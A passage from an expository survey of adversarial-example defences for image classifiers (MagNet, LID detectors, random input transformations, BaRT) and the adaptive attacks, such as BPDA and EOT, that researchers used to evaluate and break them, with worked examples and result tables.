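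Rⱼ is a reformer, Dⱼ a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold. The second term pushes every reformer's output towards the target class, and the third penalises any detector score above its threshold. The attackers made their own detectors stricter than the real ones, so that images that passed them would probably pass the real ones too.

The attackers used random targets for the first 1,000 test images and ran 10,000 iterations per image. On MNIST the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time, and the distortion rose from 0.30 to 0.45. The attackers set κ to 1, whereas MagNet had withstood static attacks with κ at 40 and 100. The attack succeeded at the lower setting because the attackers knew the defence, although they had not searched for the best settings.

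They also broke APE-GAN, which uses a generative network to clean images before classification. Cleaning the adversarial images left them about a third further from the originals than they had been.

### A static attack with sparser changes

An attacker can beat MagNet without knowing about it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) made untargeted examples against the undefended classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. They raised κ in steps of 5 over the same ranges as Meng and Chen. The table gives each attack's highest success rate, the κ that produced it and the average L2 distortion. β is EAD's weight on L1 distortion.

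| Attack | MNIST success | κ | L2 | CIFAR-10 success | κ | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 10% | 15 | 1.48 | 52% | 20 | 0.13 |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 46.2% | 20 | 2.17 | 69.2% | 15 | 0.24 |
| EAD, β = 0.01 | 87.8% | 15 | 2.51 | 74.5% | 15 | 0.38 |
| EAD, β = 0.1 | 90.2% | 15 | 2.80 | 78.6% | 15 | 0.68 |

Every attack did best at a κ of 15 or 20. The detectors rejected more images at higher values of κ, so a test at κ = 40 alone would have made MagNet look better than it was.

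Lu and colleagues attribute EAD's advantage to its use of L1, but their L1 figures cannot all be right. For EAD at β = 0.1 on MNIST, they report an average L1 distortion of 0.433 and an L2 distortion of 2.803, although the L1 distortion of an image can never be smaller than its L2 distortion. They also had to train their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the original results. C&W succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-10 images against this copy but on fewer than 20% against the original, so the copy was probably weaker. EAD's lead over C&W is still informative because both attacks were tested on the same copy.

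EAD at β = 0.1 also needed more L2 distortion than Carlini and Wagner's attack, even though theirs was targeted and therefore harder. The comparison is rough because the networks and the copies of MagNet differed, but it fits the idea that an attacker who knows the defence needs less distortion.

Attempts to strengthen MagNet had mixed results. On MNIST, adding the two probability-comparing detectors cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Enlarging the autoencoders from 3 to 256 filters per layer helped against C&W but raised EAD's best rate to 94.3%. With both changes, EAD still reached 66.3%. A tester who tried only β = 0.001 against this last version would have measured a success rate of at most 14.1%, so tests need to vary both β and κ.

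Reconstruction is still used, sometimes with equally narrow tests. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests an autoencoder against one kind of noise and leaves gradient-based attacks to later work. Some detectors of AI-generated images also rely on reconstruction error, but treat a low error as a sign that an image is fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, raised that error with imperceptible changes, so that fakes passed as real. The altered images also transferred between detectors.

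### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many. If they fill a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore indicates the number of dimensions around a point. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an image and its k nearest neighbours:

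LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ(x) / rₖ(x) ) )⁻¹

The local intrinsic dimensionality estimate is high when a point's neighbours are at nearly equal distances. It is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 9.1 for three at 3.2, 3.6 and 4.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality because an attacker can change every pixel and push the image off its low-dimensional manifold. The image's neighbours would then come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one alone.

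The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality at each layer of the classifier, using distances between the layer's activations for the input and for a batch of 100 ordinary images. A logistic regression then combines the estimates. Ma and colleagues trained it on adversarial, unaltered and randomly noisy images. They reported the AUC, the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random legitimate image. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Against the C&W attack, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10.

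Ma and colleagues tested the LID detector with default attack settings, which for C&W meant κ = 0, and left the effect of attack confidence to future work. They also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID score to the C&W objective, but the attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers. Because C&W has no distortion limit, Athalye and colleagues took this failure as a sign that the optimiser was stuck. The gradient of the LID score depends on the image's current nearest neighbours, but the best direction for the attack may be towards different neighbours.

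### High-confidence examples against LID

Athalye and colleagues therefore dropped the LID term and made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. They report 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distortion of 0.031. In their fuller account, they report 2% accuracy at 0.015, with the detector accepting 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of unaltered ones. Accuracy should not be higher at the larger distortion, so they may have counted detected images differently in the two figures. Either way, this static attack defeated the detector, which the adaptive attack had failed to do.

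*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) found the same drop in detection on four datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, LID caught 81% to 91% of C&W examples at κ = 0 and less than 2% at κ = 50. It therefore flagged high-confidence examples less often than legitimate images.

A simplified calculation suggests why. It uses the softmax layer for a ten-class problem, with k = 20 and ten images of each class in the batch. The network gives most ordinary images a probability near 1 for a single class, but splits its probability between two classes for an adversarial image at κ = 0. The 20 nearest neighbours of this adversarial image are the ten images from each of those two classes, all about 0.71 away, so its LID is very high. An ordinary image has ten neighbours at a distance near 0 and ten about 1.41 away, so its LID is low. At high κ, the adversarial image has a probability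 near 1 for the wrong class and lies among that class's images, so its LID is low too.

On this account, the detector had learned to recognise images near the decision boundary, which is where C&W leaves them at κ = 0. This fits the layer-by-layer results on CIFAR-10, where LID separated adversarial from ordinary images only in the last layers and most clearly at the softmax. But Ma and colleagues also tested an iterated gradient attack that ran for 50 steps, well past the boundary, and a detector trained on FGSM still reached an AUC of 91.61% against it. That attack's L2 perturbations were about nine times as large as C&W's, so the detector may have picked up a different signal.

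Another detector in the same tests depended more clearly on the boundary. It measured how much the network's predictions varied when random neurons were switched off. After being trained on FGSM examples, it had an AUC of 2.65% against the 50-step attack, so it nearly always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than legitimate ones. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten earlier detectors and concluded that the supposedly intrinsic properties of adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

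### Retraining LID at each κ

A defender might respond by training on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this by training a separate detector for each attack and each κ, then testing it on the same attack at the same κ. These are the shares of examples it caught:

| κ | MNIST, C&W | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-10, EAD |
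| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.6% | 60.4% | 89.2% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 36.5% | 43.2% | 46.9% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 45.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training at the right κ helped, since the detector caught about 40% of adversarial examples at κ = 40, compared with less than 2% in Shan and colleagues' tests at κ = 50. But even with the attacker's exact settings, it missed more than half of the high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu do not give false positive rates for these figures, so the detector may be worse than it looks here.

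Detection was worse when one detector was trained on all five values of κ together. The detection rate for C&W on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 fell from 89.2% to 44.6%, and no attack on either dataset was detected more than 45% of the time. A logistic regression uses one linear boundary to classify the LID values, and perhaps no such boundary separates ordinary images from adversarial examples at every κ.

A later version of the method, multiLID, keeps each neighbour's log ratio as a separate feature instead of averaging them, as described in *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023). With ten neighbours and eight layers, this gives the detector 80 features instead of 8. The detector still has to learn from some set of adversarial examples. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues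 (2021) observed that researchers had often used LID without fully explaining why it works, which makes it hard to predict where it will fail.

### Where success peaks as κ rises

The next table shows where untargeted static attacks did best. "Transfer" means Lu, Chen and Yu made the examples on a different network from the one they attacked.

| Defence and dataset | Attack | κ tested | Best κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
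| Feature squeezing, MNIST | C&W, EAD | 10–40 | 40 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | C&W, EAD | 10–70 | 70 |
| MagNet, MNIST | C&W | 0–40 | 15 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0–100 | 20 |
| LID, MNIST | C&W | 0–40 | 30 |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0–40 | 40, nearly level from 20 |
| LID, MNIST, transfer | C&W, EAD | 0–40 | 40 |

Attack success rises steadily when a larger margin can overcome the main obstacle, as it can with squeezing or a change of network. In the transfer test, the share of C&W examples that fooled the second network and also passed its detector rose from under 1% at κ = 0 to 61% at κ = 40. More examples fooled the network as κ increased, while the detection rate showed no clear trend.

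When the defence also checks how unusual the input is, attack success peaks at intermediate values of κ. Suppose 10% of images survive the reformer at κ = 5, 70% at κ = 15 and all of them at κ = 40, while the shares that pass the detector at those settings are 95%, 80% and 5%. If the two outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds on 9.5%, 56% and 5% of images. A tester who tried only κ = 5 and κ = 40 would miss the setting where the defence is weakest.

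Testing only the largest κ is therefore not enough unless the tester already knows that attack success keeps rising with κ, which takes a sweep to establish. The steps must be small enough to catch a peak like MagNet's between 10 and 20. They should also be scaled to the network's logits, since κ = 20 is a tiny margin on a distilled network with logits 100 times the usual size.

The best κ can differ from image to image. Suppose that, out of ten images, κ = 10 succeeds on images 1 to 4, κ = 20 on images 3 to 8 and κ = 40 on images 7 to 9. The best single setting, κ = 20, succeeds on 60% of the images, but an attacker who can test each version beforehand succeeds on 90%. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring the best attack on each image. The success rate of the best single κ is a fairer measure for an attacker who gets only one try and no feedback.

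A tester should also record how many examples fool the undefended network at each κ, to tell whether the detector is working or the attack's optimiser is failing. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested LID, feature squeezing and MagNet's detector, included a high-confidence C&W attack. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier correctly labelled 46.5% of the images from that attack, compared with 0.8% for PGD.

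Even a complete sweep of attack strengths can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. Shan and colleagues trained a network to misclassify any image containing a hidden pattern, called a trapdoor. Gradient attacks tended to exploit the trapdoor, and the detector looked for the activations it produces. The detector caught 97% to 100% of C&W examples as κ went from 0 to 100, and did best above 80 because high-confidence attacks were more likely to exploit the trapdoor.

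*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) attacked the detector directly within the defence's original L∞ limit of 8/255. When the network misclassified the image, each step made its activations less like the trapdoor's. Otherwise, each step pushed towards a misclassification in a direction chosen to avoid restoring that similarity. The attack reduced the detection rate to 0% at a false positive rate of 10%. Shan and colleagues then added randomness and more layers to the defence, but Carlini did not test that version.

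## Compression, quilting and random transformations on ImageNet

An ImageNet photograph has far more detail than an MNIST digit or a CIFAR-10 picture, so a defence can alter it more heavily before the subject becomes hard to recognise. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five alterations and preferred the two that left an attacker without a usable gradient. Later defences went further and chose at random among many transformations. The apparent success of these defences depended more on how well the attacker estimated the gradient than on the distortion budget.

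### Five transformations

Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Bit-depth reduction is the rounding step from feature squeezing, and here it leaves 3 bits, or eight levels, per colour. JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100 discards some fine detail.

Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixel values at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the image z that solves

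minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for the values that were kept and 0 for the others, so the first term penalises z only for differing from the kept values. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels at 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.50 has a total variation of 0.08, and lowering the third pixel to 0.50 reduces it to zero. With λ = 0.03, the solver smooths away many small specks but keeps strong edges, because removing an edge would take z too far from the kept values.

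Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from unaltered training images. For each position in the input, the algorithm finds the most similar patches, inserts one of them and cuts the overlaps so the seams are hard to see. The result contains none of the attacker's pixels, but the attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

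Guo and colleagues thought a strong defence needed to be both random and hard to differentiate. Total variation minimisation has both properties, as does quilting when it picks at random among the ten nearest patches. Cropping is random, but gradients pass through it, while rounding and JPEG compression have no useful gradient but are deterministic.

### A test that enlarged finished attacks

In the first test, the attacker had the weights of the classifier, a ResNet-50, but did not know that images were transformed before classification. Guo and colleagues call this a grey-box setting, and the attacks were static. They measured distortion by the normalised L2 dissimilarity, ‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ averaged over the images. The network classified 76% of unaltered images correctly, so no defence could be expected to do better. It classified 40–60% of the adversarial images correctly with cropping,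 and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting.

Training new networks on transformed images helped considerably. When the researchers reused the adversarial images made against the ordinary network, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks, even at a dissimilarity near 0.08. They then attacked the new networks directly, still without including the transformation. These are the accuracies at a dissimilarity of 0.06:

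| Defence | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The last row shows a network trained on adversarial examples made against several other networks. It looks much weaker than the transformations against the three iterative attacks, but the attacker had access to all of that defence and only part of each of the other three. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

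They plotted accuracy against what they called the strength of the adversary, but the C&W attack was no better optimised at higher strengths. They ran it for 100 iterations at κ = 0, with a fixed weight on the misclassification term, then scaled the finished perturbation to the desired dissimilarity. Sharma and Chen had run it for far longer and searched for the weight. Scaling enlarges the perturbation without changing its direction, which was computed for a network with no transformation in front of it.

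Suppose, for example, that an attacker can add a fine pattern or a coarse one to an image. Each unit of the fine pattern raises the wrong class's score relative to the right class's by 10 logits, and each unit of the coarse pattern raises it by 2. The right class starts 1 logit ahead. The defence removes the fine pattern completely and leaves the coarse one unchanged.

| Attack | Fine | Coarse | L2 | Wrong class's lead behind the defence |
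| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that fools the bare network | 0.096 | 0.019 | 0.098 | −0.96 |
| The same change × 5.1 | 0.490 | 0.098 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| The same change × 26 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Smallest change chosen with the defence in view | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The static attack puts nearly all its distortion into the fine pattern because that fools the undefended network with the least distortion. Scaling up the resulting perturbation eventually reaches the boundary, but takes five times the distortion that a better direction needs. As with the clipped attacks on feature squeezing, the tester must optimise again at each budget, and here must also include the transformation in the optimisation.

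### BPDA, worked on one pixel

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for attacking through transformations that have no useful gradient, such as rounding. It uses the real transformation in the forward pass to compute the loss, and a differentiable approximation in the backward pass to compute the gradient.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A transformation T designed to preserve the picture satisfies T(x) ≈ x, so its derivative should behave roughly like the derivative of x, which is 1. The attacker then computes the bare network's gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the untransformed one:

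∇ₓ J(T(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ J(u), evaluated at u = T(x)

This is the straight-through approximation. Take an image with one pixel, rounded to 3 bits, so the permitted values are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The wrong class's lead is 10(u − 0.45), where u is the value that the network receives. The pixel starts at 0.40. The exact gradient of the defended network is zero there, and an attack that follows it never moves. With the stand-in, the gradient of the lead is 10 at every step, and an attack with a step size of 0.04 proceeds as follows:

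| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Lead without rounding | Lead with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.429 | −0.5 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.429 | −0.1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.429 | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.571 | 0.7 | 1.21 |

For the first two steps, the pixel moves but the defended network's output stays the same. At the third, the pixel passes 0.5 and rounds up, and the label flips. Keeping the real rounding on the forward pass matters as much as replacing it on the backward pass. An attacker who left the rounding out of both would have stopped at 0.48, which fools the undefended network but not the defended one. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes against other defences, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely.

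BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The attacker can also use a closer approximation of the transformation than the identity function, such as a neural network trained to imitate it.

### EOT

A random transformation causes a different problem. The attacker can compute a gradient for one random draw, but the defence will use another. EOT aims at the average over all draws, which is possible because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

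∇ₓ E[J(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ J(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ J(tⱼ(x))

At each step the attacker draws n new random transformations t₁ to tₙ, applies each to the current image, computes the n gradients and moves along their average. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 5 under half of the crops and lowers it at a rate of 3 under the other half. The gradient from a single crop has the wrong sign for that pixel half the time, but the average rate is +1, so brightening the pixel helps the attacker overall.

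If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the techniques. For each draw, they run the real transformation on the forward pass and use the stand-in on the backward pass, then average the gradients over the draws.

Athalye and colleagues attacked cropping with EOT, and attacked rounding and JPEG compression with BPDA, using the identity function as the approximation. They combined EOT and BPDA to attack total variation minimisation and quilting. They tested the attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images with random target classes. Against the strongest defence, accuracy fell to 0% and the classifier gave every image the attacker's chosen label. The adversarial images had a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered. The best transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy at that distortion under the static attacks.

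(Athalye and colleagues list the distortion as 0.005 in their summary of results. This appears to be the root-mean-square change per colour value, or a little over one step out of 255. Dividing it by 0.5, a plausible root-mean-square brightness for a photograph, gives 0.01. The figure of 0.05 elsewhere in their text is probably a misprint.)

Their attack assumed full knowledge of the defence. After talking to its designers, they noted that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

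EOT also worked outside classification. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applied it, with ten draws per step, to a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Random JPEG compression and blurring had looked effective against an ordinary iterated attack, but they added only marginal robustness against EOT, and random colour changes added none.

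### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler random defence. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a 331 × 331 black background. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and requires no retraining. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second of 107 entries in the 2017 competition where a median-filter entry came fourth.

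The researchers tested three attackers. One did not know about the defence, one attacked a single fixed pattern, and one attacked 21 fixed patterns together. All the images were ones that the networks had originally classified correctly. These are the accuracies for the Inception-v3 network:

| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns | On the 21 patterns themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
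| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 0.6% |
| C&W | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% | 0.6% |

The C&W attack defeated almost all of the 21 patterns it was given, but the network still classified 62.9% of the adversarial images correctly when it used new patterns. FGSM was less effective against the 21 patterns but kept nearly all of its effect on new ones. Xie and colleagues had expected this because an iterative attack can fit its perturbation closely to the network it is given, while a single-step attack cannot.

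Xie and colleagues wrote that the strongest possible attack would target all 12,528 patterns, but they ruled it out as "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might not converge. EOT does not need to include every pattern at every step. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns throughout the attack, so the perturbation could not fit a fixed set, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (8/255). They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten of ten random draws.

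That attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, later found that even this was far more than necessary. They ran the same attack for 200 steps with one draw per step, and it still succeeded on every image, although it could have seen at most 1.6% of the patterns. On Guo and colleagues' defence, 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 100% for 30 draws. (According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, this retest covered only random cropping.)

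An ordinary attack with a small enough step size already averages over the randomness, because consecutive steps use different random draws and their errors partly cancel. The number of possible patterns is therefore a poor measure of a defence's strength. If most patterns have similar gradients, an attacker needs to sample only a few of them.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The next large attempt, *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* by Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), used more varied transformations. Its defence, BaRT, has 25 of them, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, denoising and colour changes. For each image, BaRT randomly selects up to ten transformations, their parameters and the order in which to apply them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences of k out of n transformations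 as n!/(n − k)!, or about 12 trillion for ten out of 25.

Its designers knew that BPDA and EOT had beaten earlier defences, and they tested BaRT against both. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, for use on the backward pass, and ran EOT with 40 iterations, more than anyone had reported before. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, each transformation alone fell to attack every time, while the combination held up much better. Here is the accuracy on ImageNet:

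| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with five BaRT transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with ten BaRT transformations | 65% | 36% |

Raff and colleagues described the rise from 1.5% to 36% as a "24x improvement". Targeted attacks on the ten-transformation version never succeeded. The tests took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines, and Raff and colleagues presented the amount of computation required as part of the protection.

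Sitawarin (2022) acknowledged in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* that this was a state-of-the-art attack at the time. But the attack used its computation to follow poor gradients.

### Why the learned stand-ins failed

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT with its designers' advice, since the original code and weights were not public. They tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Most of the transformations turned out to have ordinary gradients, so for those an attacker needs no stand-in at all. The researchers kept the budget (16/255), the number of steps (40) and the loss the same and varied only the backward pass:

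| Backward pass | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned stand-ins for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients, learned stand-ins for the rest | 25.24% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.06% |

Both versions were about 88% accurate on unaltered images. Using a trained network as a stand-in for the transformations gave a weaker attack than treating them as if they did nothing.

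Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four causes. The stand-in networks used small filters, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away, but a crop can move part of a 224 × 224 photograph much further. Training may also have produced poor imitations of transformations that the networks could have learned. The networks were trained on untransformed images, but during an attack they received images already altered by other transformations. Finally, the attack multiplies the stand-ins' gradients together, so errors build up. If each of ten stand-ins preserved 80% of the useful signal, only 11% would be left.

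Xiao and Zheng (2019) used this build-up of errors in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*. Before classifying an image, their defence adds strong adversarial noise made against a second network, changing each colour value by up to 0.2. It makes the noise in several steps, each containing operations with no gradient. BPDA found adversarial examples when the defence took one or two steps but hardly any when it took more than four. Xiao and Zheng counted this as robustness, but the BaRT results suggest that the attack may have failed because its stand-ins were poor, and that an attack with better gradients might break the defence.

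For this reason, Sitawarin and colleagues advise designers of random defences to use only differentiable transformations, which make the defence easier to attack but the test results more trustworthy.

### Noisy gradients and the number of draws

Randomness makes an attack harder even when the gradients are exact. To study this effect separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from a pool of 33 differentiable transformations. They used an automatic search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one, to maximise accuracy under attack. The defence averages the network's probabilities over many random draws of the transformations and returns the class with the highest average.

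The attacker's gradient varies from draw to draw. Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 4. L∞ attacks use only the gradient's sign. One draw gives the right sign about 60% of the time, an average of ten draws about 79%, and an average of 100 about 99%.

For smooth convex problems, the error of an attack after T steps is on the order of

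1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the scatter of the gradient estimates. Averaging n draws divides σ by √n. If σ is large, halving the second term takes four times as many steps, or four times as many draws at each step. Neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but across the losses that Sitawarin and colleagues tried, lower scatter did go with a stronger attack.

They first reduced the scatter by changing the loss. Standard EOT computes cross-entropy separately for each draw, then averages. With two classes, the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. A draw in which the right class leads by 8 logits gets a weight of 0.0003, while a draw in which it already trails by 2 gets 0.88. Draws that are already misclassified therefore dominate the gradient. The new attack averages the logits over all draws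 and increases the gap between the highest wrong-class logit and the right-class logit, which gives every draw equal weight.

The second change reduced the part of the gradient that passes through the network's main blocks relative to its shortcut connections, which made gradients from different draws agree better. The third was an optimiser with several kinds of momentum, meaning that each step keeps some of the direction of earlier ones. Random errors then tend to cancel, and consistent directions build up. These are the accuracies of the tuned defence:

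| Attack | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Imagenette (16/255) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Standard EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, using only the new optimiser lowered accuracy to 23%, and using the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%, so all three contributed. Accuracy levelled off only after more than 1,000 attack steps.

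AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks designed for defences without randomness. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. Against a random defence, that misclassification may be the chance result of one random draw, and the defence may classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept about 30% accuracy while an undefended network kept none. Adversarial training with the new attack raised the defence's accuracy to 41.30%, but a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with no random transformations, reached 45.30%. The gap was much wider on Imagenette, where the adversarially trained defence reached 8.68% and the Mądry network 37.10%.

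A few months after the retest, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defences to have withstood attacks tailored to it.

Researchers have disagreed about how many draws are enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten because its tests showed no significant gain from more. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that about 10 to 30 is usual, and argues that a fair test must judge the defence by its average prediction, using enough draws to estimate it accurately. Otherwise an attacker may count an image as a success because of a few unrepresentative draws. The number needed depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, so a number that was enough for one defence may not be enough for another.

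An attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations can take more steps or average over more random draws in each step. Gao and colleagues compared these options and found that averaging helped only when the defence was random enough. Against a defence that rotated images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each did exactly as well as ten steps with five draws each. Against heavy Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 0.5), 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

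### Paying for randomness with accuracy

A defence that makes heavy random changes to images also reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images, so designers usually retrain the network on transformed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the protection, because if the network gives the same answer whatever the random draw, attacking the defended network is the same as attacking the undefended one.

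They demonstrate this in a setting simple enough to calculate. The input is one number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around either −1 or +1, and the classifier answers according to its sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, which the retrained classifier subtracts again on average. A final version takes a majority vote over many draws. With a standard deviation of 1 for the defence and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

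| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Still correct under attack, as a share of those correct before | Still correct under attack, as a share of all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the conditional figure in the third column, where the random shift appears to help, though the improvement fades as accuracy recovers. The last column shows that adding randomness reduces the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The conditional figure rises only because the defence already misclassifies many of the more vulnerable inputs without any attack. The majority vote returns the classifier to its original performance.

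Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs when they applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images, with an attack budget of 8/255. Before retraining, the defence blocked many attacks but lowered accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy above 90% but also raised the attacks' success rate to nearly 100%. The trade-off was weaker with Gaussian noise, which at high levels still gave some resistance to targeted attacks after retraining.

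The theorem covers only the simple setting, and the researchers say randomness can still hinder an attacker who has only a few queries and does not know the transformations. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over added noise, still guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result. For future defences, the researchers suggest looking for randomness that disturbs adversarial images but not ordinary ones.

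### Larger budgets and better gradients

A large distortion budget does not make up for a wrong gradient. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, Guo and colleagues' static C&W attack left the three retrained networks with 31% to 48% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used gradients that accounted for the transformations and reached 0% with a sixth of that distortion. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT remained effective up to a budget of 32/255, but they measured this with stand-ins that gave a weaker attack than the identity function. At half that budget, better gradients reduced a tuned defence of the same kind to 6% accuracy.

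Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that designers often reuse an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. BaRT's designers used the right techniques, BPDA and EOT, but the result depended on the particular stand-ins, loss and optimiser.

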